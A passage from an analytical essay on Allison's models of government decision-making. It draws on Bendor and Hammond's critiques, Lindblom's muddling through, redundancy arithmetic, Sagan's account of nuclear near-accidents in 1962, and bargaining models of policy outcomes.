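| *y* fails | (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*) | *w* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *w*) |

Someone who knew the two success rates would choose *x* every time. The learner never settles on either option, because each failure of *x* pushes some probability back to *y*. According to Bendor and Hammond, the learner chooses *x* in the long run with a frequency of

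(1 − *q*) / [(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)]

With success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, this is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 71 percent.

They do not derive the formula in the article, but the table makes it possible. Multiply the change in *w* in each row by the probability of that row and add up the four products. After some rearranging, the average change in *w* is

(1 − *b*) · [(1 − *q*) − ((1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)) · *w*] + (*a* − (1 − *b*)) · (*p* − *q*) · *w*(1 − *w*)

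The first part is positive when *w* is below Bendor and Hammond's value and negative when it is above, so it pulls *w* towards that value. The second part is zero when *a* = 1 − *b*, which means that the administrator learns equally fast from success and failure. The average change is then a straight-line function of *w*, and the long-run average of *w* is exactly the value in the formula.

When the administrator learns at different speeds from success and failure, the second part does not disappear, and the formula is no longer exact (unless the two options are equally good). If the administrator learns four times as fast from success as from failure, with *a* = 0.04 and 1 − *b* = 0.01, the better option is chosen about 86 percent of the time. If learning from failure is four times as fast, the share falls to about 64 percent. Bendor and Hammond do not state the condition *a* = 1 − *b*,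 and they let *a* and *b* take any values between 0 and 1, so their formula is a special case. Their main point, that the administrator never stops switching, still holds as long as both options sometimes fail and failure has some effect.

It is less clear that this behaviour is unpredictable. If the administrator learns slowly, predicting a repeat of the last choice is right about 59 percent of the time (0.71 squared plus 0.29 squared), and always predicting *x* is right about 71 percent of the time. An observer who knows the rule can only give odds for the next choice, but can predict quite accurately how often the administrator will choose *x* over the next thousand decisions. This is little help to a minister who wants to know what an agency will do tomorrow, though an auditor reviewing ten years of the agency's decisions would find them very regular.

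Learning models like this one have since become common. In *Modelling bounded rationality in organizations*, Puranam, Stieglitz and colleagues count individual adaptation through search and learning among the main types of formal work in the field.

### Many rules at once

The other three counterexamples concern what happens when an organization has many rules.

Allison compared leaders to chess players who can only move the pieces they have. Bendor and Hammond find the comparison odd, because chess is a standard example of a few rules producing great complexity. It has six kinds of piece and 64 squares, yet a game can go 400 ways after each player has moved once, 197,281 ways after two moves each, and more than 119 million ways after three. A navy has more kinds of pieces than a chess set, each with more procedures, so Bendor and Hammond treat chess as a lower limit on the complexity of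 a clash between two governments.

This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the number of possible games is a poor guide to how predictable a particular player is. A player who always opens the same way is easy to predict, and Allison argued partly that organizations behave this way. Leaders in a crisis also have little time to find new combinations. In principle the Air Force could have assembled a small strike on the Soviet missiles from procedures it already had, but it fell back on its existing plan.

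The fifth counterexample is a rule that creates other rules. Bendor and Hammond imagine a Defense Department that spends 10 percent of its budget on research and development every year. The rule is very simple, but the money produces new weapons, each with its own operating procedures. The department's research share next year will be the same as this year, as Allison would forecast. But it is much harder to predict how the department will fight in twenty years, because it will be using weapons and procedures that do not exist yet.

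A sixth reason that standard procedures may not make governments predictable is that some agencies have a great many rules. The American tax code, for example, has accumulated exemptions and modifications for decades. More than one rule may apply to a case, and it may not be clear which takes priority. The conditions for applying a rule are also often vague. Bendor and Hammond use the example of judges, whose decisions are supposed to follow legal rules. Someone who knew every rule might still be unable to say which precedent a judge would rely on. Bendor and Hammond propose a good test for Model II, which is whether one could have predicted which rule the organization would apply. In most of Allison's examples, the analyst identifies the routine after the event. It would have been hard to guess before the crisis, for instance, that the label "mobile" in a manual would shape the plan for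 an air strike.

Such sets of rules may grow in a regular pattern. Kawai, Lang and Li model policies whose rules become entangled, so that a policymaker who deletes one rule has to delete others as well. Because this can slow the policymaker's progress or even move policy in the wrong direction, the policymaker has a reason to add new rules and leave the old ones alone. If that is right, an outsider could predict that a set of rules will get longer, but would become less able to predict what officials will do under it.

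The conditional prediction is also difficult in all three of these cases. The observer needs one rule and one input with tit for tat or the chaotic rule, but with the tax code must first work out which of several thousand rules matters.

### How far the counterexamples go

Generalizing from these examples, Bendor and Hammond suspect that simple rules lead to simple behaviour only if the rules are deterministic and linear, do not combine in complex ways, and do not generate further rules, and if random shocks do not reach the organization. They doubt that many scholars would confidently assert all five conditions. In their conclusion, they call the proposition that simple rules lead to simple, predictable behaviour "almost surely wrong".

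Simple behaviour does not strictly require all five conditions, as the examples show. The chaotic rule is nonlinear, but with *k* = 2 it settles down within a few steps. The learning rule involves chance, but if failure has no effect (*b* = 1), the administrator eventually sticks to one option for good, sometimes the worse one. Random shocks do not change the behaviour of a player who always betrays.

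The five conditions don't guarantee predictability either. The list leaves out the sixth example, and a code with many conflicting rules could meet all five and still confuse an outside observer. The rule "next time, do 1 minus what you did last time" is deterministic and linear, and starting from 0.2 it gives 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and so on. This is about as predictable as behaviour can be, yet a forecast of "the same as last time" is always wrong.

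The examples show that simple rules can produce complex behavior, and Model II offers no reason to think that governments avoid such cases. Allison's forecast therefore does not follow from the premise that officials use simple rules. It could still be right most of the time, but that would need its own evidence. The examples do not show how often such cases occur in government, and Bendor and Hammond say they are not making an empirical claim about any agency.

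Evidence that a government's behavior at t + 1 resembles its behavior at t should cover the full range of changes, including the large ones. Suppose an agency's budget changes by 2 percent in nineteen years out of twenty and by 60 percent in the other. A forecast of no change is off by less than 5 points a year on average, but it misses the year of most interest. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that researchers should test models of policy choice against full distributions of choices rather than single choices. They think that incrementalism, the view that policy changes in small steps, failed because it had no theory of how governments process information. Their own theory is that governments respond out of proportion to the information they receive, and they use this to explain both the long quiet periods and the sudden large changes. If they are right, "t + 1 resembles t" describes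 quiet periods fairly well but is a poor guide to crises.

### Muddling through as a model

An earlier and more famous theory of small steps was meant as advice. In *The science of "muddling" through* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom imagined an administrator in charge of inflation policy. The textbook method would require the administrator to rank every relevant value by importance, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and then to rate every possible policy against them. Lindblom thought that nobody could do this for a complex problem. According to *"Muddling Through"?*, a University of Utah page on the article, the textbook or "root" method settles goals before it analyses policies, while the "branch" method of muddling through does both together.

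Lindblom's argument was verbal, and by the 1990s the debate about it had stalled. Bendor's *A Model of Muddling Through* (1995) formalized the argument to give critics a clearer target. The model covers three practices that Lindblom recommended, which Bendor calls seriality (returning to the same problem repeatedly), redundancy (having several policymakers work on the same problem), and local search (looking for new policies close to the current one). Bendor then asked when each practice helps, varying the kind of conflict between policy areas.

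Seriality and redundancy help if policy areas do not conflict, or if they conflict in certain ways. Under other, equally realistic kinds of conflict, the claims that they help are both false. The case for local search, Lindblom's best-known and most disputed idea, is weaker still. Bendor found that the claim for its advantages fails in many plausible settings.

A made-up example makes these results less surprising. Suppose each attempt on a problem has a 30 percent chance of finding a better policy, and policymakers never adopt a worse one. After five attempts they have an 83 percent chance of having improved on the original policy, so persistence helps. Now suppose there are two agencies, one for roads and one for rivers, and each improvement gains 3 points for the agency that makes it and loses 5 for the other. After five improvements each, both agencies have gained 15 points from their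 own changes and lost 25 from the other's, so both are 10 points worse off than if neither had tried.

Local search can fail even without conflict. Suppose nine policies in a row have values of 2, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 7. An official who starts at the second policy and compares it only with its neighbours will move to the third and stop there, with a value of 5, because both of its neighbours are worse. The best policy, with a value of 9, is five places away. A wider search would have found it, provided the official could recognize a good policy from that distance.

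That proviso is the best argument on Lindblom's side. In the Stanford Graduate School of Business article *Jonathan Bendor*, Bendor himself recommends local search for hard problems, because options that resemble existing ones are easier to design and people make many errors when they judge radically different ones. *Cautious Exploitation* presents a more recent model that separates the difficulty of finding a good option from the difficulty of judging it. The conventional advice to explore deliberately holds up when the main challenge is finding a good option whose quality is then obvious, but it is much less reliable when people can judge an option only after trying it for a while. The latter is probably true of many foreign policy decisions.

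Yayavaram and Chanda (2021) judge Lindblom more favourably. They use an NK model, which simulates an organization making many decisions, with each decision's payoff depending on several of the others. They find that muddling through performs very well when this interdependence is high. Their result does not contradict Bendor's on conflict, because an NK model normally gives the whole organization a single score and so does not represent members with separate interests that a good decision could harm.

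Local search also supplies the premise that Allison's forecast needs. If officials consider only policies close to the current one, tomorrow's policy must resemble today's, whatever rule they use to choose and whatever happens outside the government. The forecast therefore depends on an assumption about where officials look, not on the simplicity of their rules. Bendor's results make that assumption harder to take for granted, because one cannot defend it by arguing that local search generally works best.

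In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) corrected his 1995 claim that incrementalism had simply faded away. He now called that claim badly off the mark, because incrementalism's main components were thriving in computer science and operations research, often combined with the exact optimization that Lindblom had contrasted with his own method. He still thought that muddling through had almost disappeared as a single strategy for making decisions. Lindblom's criticism of the textbook method had done better, and Bendor judged that the evidence for its two main supports, the mental limits of individuals and the effect of conflicting preferences on policy, had grown stronger since 1959.

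## The claim that organizations reason worse than their members

Allison moved directly from the premise that officials are as limited as Simon and Lindblom thought to a claim about organizations. He wrote in the 1971 book that Simon's school stresses the "bounded character of human capabilities", and in the next sentence that firms cannot have full information or think of every alternative. Bendor and Hammond note that many organization theorists have made the same move. March himself, writing with Zur Shapira in 1982, complained that the field moved "rather cavalierly" from theories about individuals to theories about organizations.

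The limits of individuals must carry over to their organizations to some extent, and a good deal of research shows that groups can be dumber than their members, for instance when people conform. But Bendor and Hammond argue that an organization can also handle information better than any of its members, because it can work on several parts of a problem at once, assign several teams to the same part, and employ people whose training makes them think differently.

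### Many heads

March and Simon pointed out in 1958 that a person can attend to only one part of a problem at a time, whereas an organization can assign the parts to different people. If a problem breaks into twelve pieces that each take a day, one official needs twelve days and six officials need two, plus the time to fit the pieces together. ExCom used this advantage on 19 October 1962, when one group wrote the case for the blockade, another wrote the case for the air strike, and the two then criticized each other's papers.

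Specialists also make fewer mistakes in their own fields. Bendor and Hammond quote the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, whose book on errors of judgement led a colleague to ask how such a dumb species had reached the moon. Nisbett and Ross replied that the engineers, some of whom believed that redheads are hot-tempered, had used formal methods instead of everyday hunches at work, and that nobody could have solved all the problems alone.

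These gains depend on dividing the problem in the right places. The planners of the surgical air strike, for example, accepted the label "mobile" without checking it.

The case for assigning several teams to the same part comes from the Polaris submarine missile. The Navy office in charge had several teams develop one key component independently, to raise the odds that at least one would finish on time. If each of *n* independent teams succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

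1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If five teams each succeed 30 percent of the time, the probability that all of them fail is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 0.17. The office therefore gets its component about 83 percent of the time, even though no team has improved.

The word "independent" matters a great deal here. Suppose that all the teams buy an alloy from the same supplier, and that with probability *c* the alloy is useless and every team fails. To keep the comparison fair, let each team still succeed 30 percent of the time overall, which means that it does better than 30 percent when the alloy is sound. The chance that at least one team succeeds is then

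(1 − *c*) · [1 − (1 − *p*/(1 − *c*))^*n*]

| Chance that the shared cause strikes | One team | Five teams | Ten teams | Limit, however many teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| 20% | 30% | 72% | 79% | 80% |
| 50% | 30% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If the alloy is bad one time in five, the office loses about a fifth of what it gained by going from one team to five. If the alloy is bad half the time, nearly two-thirds of the gain disappears. If it is bad 70 percent of the time, it accounts for every failure, and five teams are no better than one. A manager who looked at a single team's record would see 30 percent in every row, so she could not tell from it whether hiring more teams was worthwhile.

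American intelligence had something like this problem in September 1962. Agents, refugees and reconnaissance planes were separate sources of information, but most of the analysts who received the reports shared the belief that Moscow would not send missiles to Cuba.

Employing people from different professions may reduce the danger, since people with different training tend to miss different things. Bendor and Hammond point out that what is routine in one profession can be startling in another. Environmental analysts who joined the Army Corps of Engineers asked questions about water projects that were standard in their own field but alien to the engineers. In 1962 the outsider was John McCone, a businessman who had run the CIA for less than a year and who argued from August that the Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba made most sense as protection for something more important. The official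 estimate in September nevertheless reached the opposite conclusion, so employing somebody who thinks differently is not enough if the organization's procedures average out his view.

### Compared with whom?

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon praised routines, comparing them to the trained habits of a fire company, which let its members react at once and save their attention for whatever is new. He also thought that an organization lets a person come reasonably close to objective rationality, which nobody could do alone. In Allison's chapter on the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, almost every routine causes a problem, and he asks whether the organizations under Kennedy would "drag the country over the nuclear cliff".

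Bendor and Hammond trace the disagreement to different baselines. Simon started from an individual with limited rationality, and an organization with routines looks impressive compared with such a person. *Essence of Decision* starts from Model I's perfectly rational actor, who needs no routines because he can work out the best response to anything, so any real organization looks clumsy by comparison.

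In an invented example, a perfectly rational person handles a crisis with a score of 90, one person of limited rationality scores 30, and an organization of such people with routines scores 60. Allison, who compares Model I with Model II, would compare 90 with 60 and find a loss of 30. Bendor and Hammond propose putting a single decision maker with imperfect rationality between the two models. The loss then splits into a fall of 60 from limited rationality and a rise of 30 from organization. Blaming the organization for the original loss would therefore be a mistake, because it raised the score.

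The real effect of organization could be negative, and the middle score is hard to observe because no one has ever run a blockade alone. Bendor and Hammond ask the more practical question of how well the United States could have found the missiles, stopped ships and carried Kennedy's message to the world if it had needed to invent every procedure on the spot. It would probably have done very badly, but that doesn't show how much danger its existing procedures added.

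### Routines in October 1962

The familiar layout of the Soviet missile sites, which American photo analysts recognized, is Allison's best-known example of an organization defeating its own purpose by following a routine. In late September an American military intelligence officer had noticed that anti-aircraft sites in western Cuba formed a trapezoid like those around missile bases in the Soviet Union, which helped the case for the flight that found the missiles. The officer was also following a routine, since such analysts regularly compare new photographs with old ones.

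Later Soviet testimony complicates the example. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, mocked the experts who had told Moscow that palm trees would hide the missiles. A launch site needed concrete slabs, fuel trucks and heavy equipment, which even a crew willing to ignore its manual would have had trouble hiding. So the bad advice Moscow received before its decision may explain the visible sites as much as the crews' rigid habits do.

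Historians have also corrected parts of the American story. Allison stressed the quarrel over pilots, but cloud over Cuba also delayed the U-2 flight in October. The longer gap in coverage since early September arose in large part because senior officials feared losing a plane and kept flights away from the anti-aircraft missiles. They deliberately accepted less information in return for less risk, a choice a rational actor could also have made.

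In a famous scene from Allison's account of the blockade, McNamara asks in the Navy's command room what the Navy will do if a Soviet ship refuses to stop, and Admiral George Anderson waves the manual of naval regulations and says that it is all in there. Anderson later remembered the exchange as much milder. Historians have also found that most of the Soviet ships carrying missiles had turned back on Moscow's orders before 24 October and were hundreds of miles from the blockade line, so the crews never came as close to a clash as ExCom believed at the time. McNamara's visit still shows that a civilian who asks detailed questions can find out what a routine will do before the Navy carries it out.

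McNamara told Kennedy on the 24th that the Navy would signal Soviet submarines to surface by dropping small practice charges. Asking questions had not revealed to either of them that each of the submarines near Cuba carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), three officers on the submarine B-59 voted on whether to fire theirs, and Vasili Arkhipov voted no.

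This account depends on memories recorded decades later, but it fits the redundancy formula. If each of three officers independently had a 30 percent chance of refusing, at least one would refuse about 66 percent of the time. But the three were not independent, because they were in the same hot boat, heard the same explosions, and had no word from Moscow.

*Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (Levy 1986) examines when military routines contribute to war, and Bendor and Hammond list Levy among the scholars who saw rigidity as the main lesson of Model II. The standard evidence comes from the mobilizations of 1914, when leaders learned too late what their military plans would do. When the Tsar tried to mobilize only against Austria-Hungary, his generals objected that a partial mobilization would wreck the general one. On 1 August the Kaiser, hoping that France would stay out, told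 his chief of staff to send the whole army east, and the chief of staff replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The German plan also required an immediate attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège, and the chancellor had apparently learned this only the day before.

On this evidence, a routine contributes to war when it commits a government to a step the opponent has to answer and the leaders cannot change the routine in time. They may be unable to because the plan is inflexible or because they never asked about it, and the two are easy to confuse. A German railway general argued after the war that the army could have turned east. If he was right, the chief of staff's unwillingness to turn it, or his belief that this was impossible, mattered more than the timetables. Some historians also think that ministers in 1914 fully understood that mobilization meant war.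 If so, their decision to mobilize fits a unitary rational model, and they accepted the rigid plan as one of its drawbacks.

### Accidents during the alert

Some of the worst moments of the Cuban missile crisis came from routines that no senior official was thinking about. In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to reconstruct what American nuclear forces did during the alert. According to one reviewer, Sagan tests two theories against each other. High-reliability theorists believe good design and management can prevent serious accidents, and they cite American aircraft carriers as proof. According to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, accidents in some hazardous systems are rare but inevitable, because the parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw and too quickly for anyone to intervene.

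The stray U-2 is an example of such an interaction. On 27 October Major Charles Maultsby flew from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. The flight was part of a regular programme, and nobody had thought to cancel it. The northern lights hid the stars he was navigating by, and he strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters then took off from Alaska to protect him. Under the alert rules, ground crews had already replaced the American fighters' ordinary missiles with nuclear ones. Collecting dust and arming fighters during an alert are both sensible procedures, but together they sent pilots with nuclear weapons towards a possible fight with Soviet aircraft on the most dangerous day of the crisis.

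An Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch when the alert began. The base fitted nuclear warheads to other missiles and then, on 26 October, launched the Atlas across the Pacific as originally scheduled. Soviet observers who knew about the warheads could easily have misread the launch.

The night before, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault meant the alarm triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and the pilots believed that war had started. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

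Sagan also found that Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders. This is a different sort of failure, because the officers deliberately defeated a safeguard to get the weapons ready sooner.

Sagan judged that normal accident theory fits this record better than high-reliability theory does. A high-reliability theorist can reply that none of these incidents started a war, and that a book about failures leaves out the thousands of alert procedures that went as planned. The Union of Concerned Scientists concedes that several things must go wrong before a weapon launches or explodes by accident, and that in most past incidents only one or two did.

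The arithmetic of safeguards is the reverse of the Polaris formula. If four independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. If the confusion of a crisis makes each fail three times in ten, the chance that all four fail rises to 81 in 10,000. If an earlier fault has also disabled one of them, the chance rises to 270 in 10,000. A peacetime record with no disasters is therefore weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform in a crisis, because the alert that most strains one safeguard also strains the others.

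### Safeguards that add danger

Sagan later argued in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that adding safeguards can backfire because each extra precaution makes a system more complex. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the Air Force hurriedly turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba to give extra warning of an attack. On 28 October 1962, its operators were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the station falsely reported a missile on its way to Florida. Officers at the air defence headquarters waited for an explosion near Tampa, but none occurred.

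As another safeguard, the US Air Force sent a bomber to circle above the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the bomber's crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs aboard. If it had fallen on the base, the radar and the plane would have gone silent together, just as they would in an attack.

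Sagan turned this into a general argument in his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, about the rush to post more guards at American nuclear plants after the attacks of September 2001. Extra components can introduce a common-mode error, a single fault that makes all of them fail. He writes, in a passage quoted by Farnam Street, that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". Guards may also shirk because they expect others to be watching, and managers may overcompensate by taking more risks when they feel protected.

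Adding guards can make a plant less safe, because any guard might be an insider. Suppose that each guard independently has a 30 percent chance of stopping an intruder and a 1 percent chance of being an insider who can defeat the whole system. A plant with *n* guards is then safe with probability 0.99^*n* · (1 − 0.7^*n*). This probability is 79 percent with five guards and peaks at 88 percent with ten. It falls to 82 percent with twenty guards and to about 61 percent with fifty, when there is a 39 percent chance that at least one guard is an insider.

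The effect of shirking depends more on the details. If one guard has a 60 percent chance of catching an intruder and two relaxed guards have 40 percent each, the pair does slightly better, at 64 percent. If they relax to 30 percent each, the pair does worse, at 51 percent. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a general security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is able to backfire, but not how often it does so at real plants.

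Overcompensation may matter most for governments. In his chapter *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan favours sharing technology that makes new nuclear states' weapons safer without making them quicker to use. But he warns that a broad sharing policy could be highly counterproductive because of what those governments might come to believe. A government that trusts the locks on its weapons may feel free to keep more weapons on alert.

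The security analyst Matthew Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepts the mechanisms and adds some of his own, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. He cites interviews suggesting that the effects he added appeared at some American plants after 2001. But he points out, and says that Sagan acknowledges, that these arguments only show that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. The invented plant above partly supports his point, since every guard up to the tenth makes it safer.

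## The claim that policy is the result of bargaining inside government

Model II follows agencies up to the point where they hand their reports and plans to the people in charge, and Model III is about what happens among those people. Its central claim is that a government's behaviour results from "bargaining along regularized circuits among players positioned hierarchically within the government". Allison drew mainly on the political scientist Richard Neustadt, whose book *Presidential Power* (1960) portrayed a president who has to persuade more than he commands. In Allison's version the president is a "superpower" among many lesser but considerable powers. Bendor and Hammond note that reviewers criticized this model far more than the other two.

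The claim is that officials bargain and that the outcome is a resultant, which none of them intended. These two ideas could be true or false separately.

### Why bargain with people you can dismiss?

An American president appoints the heads of the agencies, can dismiss them at any time and has formal authority to give them orders, especially in foreign policy. So Bendor and Hammond ask why he would bargain with them at all. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, argues that the president chooses most of the players and sets the rules of the game. The president decides who has access to him, and he can raise an agency's budget, embarrass its chief or give its work to someone else. His appointees' preferences are therefore not independent of his own.

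Superiors also have reasons to avoid bargaining even when they could win. March and Simon noted in 1958 that winning reminds everyone of differences in rank and losing weakens the boss. Either way, the boss has admitted that people in the organization may legitimately want different things. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had distinguished executive policymaking from legislative policymaking, in which participants bargain as rough equals. Allison quoted from that part of Huntington's book but treated all policymaking inside the executive branch as legislative.

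A small invented game illustrates when a president bargains with an adviser. Policy is a number between 0 and 1. The president's ideal policy is 0 and his adviser's is 1, and each loses the distance between the actual policy and his ideal. The adviser proposes a policy *x*. The president can accept it and lose *x*, or overrule the adviser, set policy at 0, and lose *c* in political trouble. He accepts any proposal up to *c*, so an adviser who knows *c* proposes *c*. If *c* is 0, policy is 0 and there is no bargaining. If *c* is 0.4, policy is 0.4. Whether a president bargains therefore depends on how much political trouble he would face for overruling people, which can vary by issue.

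Bendor and Hammond trace this cost largely to supporters outside the executive branch. Congress has a constitutional role in policy, so agencies cultivate friends there, and an official who loses an argument can tell those friends about it. We can add this to the game by letting the adviser take the dispute to Congress after the president overrules him. If he does, he loses his job, which he values at 0.5, and Congress imposes his policy with probability *s*. He gains *s* on average from the policy, so he fights only if *s* is above 0.5. If *s* is 0.6, the president loses 0.6 on average by overruling him. If *s* is 0.4, the president knows the adviser won't fight, so *c* is 0.

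In this version, the president's power to dismiss subordinates deters them from fighting him, unless their allies are strong enough. Divisions among his advisers also help him. Suppose a second adviser, with supporters of her own, defends the president's policy and cuts the first adviser's chance of winning in Congress from 0.6 to 0.4. The policy then falls from 0.6 to 0, because the first adviser no longer has a threat worth carrying out. The political scientist Robert Art made the same point without a formal model in a 1973 critique of Allison, arguing that the president has considerable leeway to do what he wants when senior officials are split. Bendor and Hammond conclude that a president must bargain with his subordinates mainly when most of the political environment is hostile and he lacks the support to counter it.

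Some evidence suggests that *c* varies in this way. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl, who tested several models of how presidents deal with subordinates. He found that bureaucratic politics flourished mostly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it. Francis Rourke, reviewing Allison's book in 1972, thought that bargaining models suited domestic policy much better than foreign policy, because domestic agencies compete with the president on more equal terms. Advisers may know things that the president does not, but Bendor and Hammond doubt that they would bargain with this knowledge, because an official who tried to strike a deal would alert the president that he was missing something.

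### Disagreeing about goals and disagreeing about beliefs

Officials who share the same goals can still argue fiercely, without bargaining, because they estimate risks differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two advisers both value removing the missiles from Cuba at 100 and a war at −1,000. They agree that a blockade has a 50 percent chance of removing the missiles and a 2 percent chance of starting a war, so both value it at 50 − 20 = 30. They also agree that an air strike has a 90 percent chance of removing the missiles. The first adviser puts the strike's risk of war at 2 percent and values it at 90 − 20 = 70. The second puts the risk at 10 percent and values it at 90 − 100 = −10. He therefore wants the strike, and she wants the blockade.

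Better information about how Moscow would react could end this dispute, because both advisers would choose the strike if the risk were below 6 percent and the blockade if it were above. Suppose instead that they agree that the risk is 5 percent, but she values a war at −2,000. He values the strike at 40 and the blockade at 30, while she values the strike at −10 and the blockade at 10. They take the same sides as before, but no fact about Moscow would make them agree. One of them has to give way, they have to make a trade, or somebody has to decide.

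James Thompson and Arthur Tuden had drawn this distinction in 1959. They expected people who agree about causes but disagree about goals to bargain, and people who agree about goals but disagree about causes to use "collegial" judgement. In the second case it makes sense to try persuasion first, because a person who believes he is right has no reason to make concessions. Allison mentioned differences in belief but did not separate them properly from differences in goals. Art thought that senior officials mostly shared a view of the world. In his account they were unanimous about using force in Korea and the Dominican Republic, and only one or two principal advisers questioned it over Cuba and Vietnam. If that is right, it is hard to see what Model III adds by describing those decisions as the result of bargaining.

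The two kinds of conflict are harder to tell apart in practice than in the example. An adviser whose goals differ from the president's has good reason to pretend he disagrees only about means, and March and Simon warned that people often conceal bargaining behind analysis. Still, one important change of mind in October 1962 looks like a change of belief. Kennedy asked the head of the Tactical Air Command whether an air strike would destroy all the missiles, and the general told him that nobody could guarantee it. This answer apparently did much to rule out the strike, and Kennedy didn't have to concede anything in exchange.

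### What is a resultant?

The second half of the claim needs a rule that turns several people's positions into one policy. Allison's metaphor from mechanics suggests that the positions are somehow added up, but he never stated the rule. To see why the rule matters, suppose the options of 1962 lie on an invented scale of forcefulness, with diplomacy at 0, the blockade at 40 and the air strike at 100. Suppose also that supporters of diplomacy have 30 percent of the influence, supporters of the blockade 30 percent and supporters of the strike 40 percent.

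One possible rule is to average the positions, weighted by influence. This gives 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 52, which no group wanted. Another is to compare the options in pairs, with each group voting for the option closer to its own position and its vote weighted by its influence. The blockade, at 40, beats diplomacy by 70 to 30 because the supporters of the strike prefer it to diplomacy. It also beats both the strike and 52 by 60 to 40, so the outcome is 40, which one group wanted. A third rule adopts the position of the largest group, which gives 100.

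| Rule | Outcome | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by influence | 52 | Nobody |
| Weighted votes on each pair of options | 40 | Supporters of the blockade |
| Largest group wins | 100 | Supporters of the air strike |

The same people with the same influence therefore produce a resultant in Allison's sense under one rule but not the other two. Averaging also depends on exact distances between the options, and these are hard to justify. If the strike moves from 100 to 200 on the scale, the average rises to 92, while the voting result stays at 40 because it depends only on the order of the options. Officials who expect averaging also have a reason to exaggerate. If the strike's supporters claim to want something at 150, such as a full invasion, the average rises to 72.

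The rule matters as well when one person is much more powerful than the rest. Suppose the president has 55 percent of the influence and wants 40, and everyone else wants 100. Weighted voting produces 40, the policy he would choose alone, while averaging produces 67.

In the override game, the policy of 0.4 is neither side's ideal, but the adviser chose it deliberately because it was the most he could get, and the president knowingly accepted it. Allison's phrase "distinct from what anyone intended" could mean that the outcome was nobody's favourite, which is true of most compromises, or that nobody foresaw it, which is a much stronger claim.

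### An explicit rule with a record

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has a model of group decisions with an explicit rule. For each participant, experts estimate a position on a scale like the one above, the resources the participant could use, and how much the issue matters to it compared with other issues (its salience). In a contest between two options, a participant's votes equal its resources times its salience times how strongly it prefers one option to the other. The option that beats all the others is the starting forecast. Participants then challenge one another in rounds. Each works out which challenges would benefit it, and those who expect to lose move towards the challenger or give in. The rounds end when the participants no longer think it worthwhile to continue, and the winning position at that point is the prediction.

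The outcome depends heavily on the strength of preferences. In the missile example, if each person's loss grows in proportion to distance, the blockade at 40 beats every alternative, as before. If losses grow with the square of distance, 52 beats every alternative, because the supporters of the strike are far from the blockade and push much harder to move the outcome. So a voting rule can also produce Allison's resultant, but only with an extra assumption about how losses grow with distance. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, this growth depends on each participant's attitude to risk.

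The model has a better forecasting record than most theories in this field. In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita published a forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would emerge as Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini, which they did in 1989. The CIA used a version of the model in the 1980s. Stanley Feder, an analyst there, later reported that its forecasts were right about 90 percent of the time and predicted the exact outcome about twice as often as conventional analysis did.

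Critics reply that outsiders cannot check most of these forecasts because they were classified or made for paying clients. The experts who supply the numbers may also deserve some of the credit, since someone who knows every participant's position and influence already knows most of the answer. Published descriptions of the model also left gaps, and in 2011 Jason Scholz, Gregory Calbert and Glen Smith wrote a paper to reconstruct how it works.

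The most useful test of Allison's claim comes from the European Union. In 2006 a team led by Robert Thomson compared several models on a large set of disputed EU laws. A simple average of the participants' positions, weighted by power and salience, did at least as well as the more elaborate models. Bueno de Mesquita answered in 2011 with a new model that beat the alternatives in most tests on the EU data. Even so, the average's good performance suggests that resultants in Allison's sense are common in some kinds of politics. EU governments have reason to give everyone something because they cannot dismiss one another and expect to meet again on the next law. This reasoning applies less to a president, who can dismiss cabinet members.

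Running such a model on ExCom would not settle that difference, because the modeler would first have to put a number on Kennedy's influence, using the historical evidence. If that number is above half, weighted voting produces whatever Kennedy wanted. If it is lower, the outcome may be different.

### Who decided in October 1962

Bendor and Hammond looked for signs of politics in Allison's account of ExCom, such as coalitions, traded favours, split-the-difference compromises and leaks to the press, and found almost none. They found instead a group that revolved around Kennedy. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, argued for the air strike in private with Kennedy, and by Allison's account he left knowing exactly "where the buck stopped". For the blockade to have been an unintended resultant of bargaining, Kennedy must have preferred something else when he chose it, and Allison offers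 no evidence that he did.

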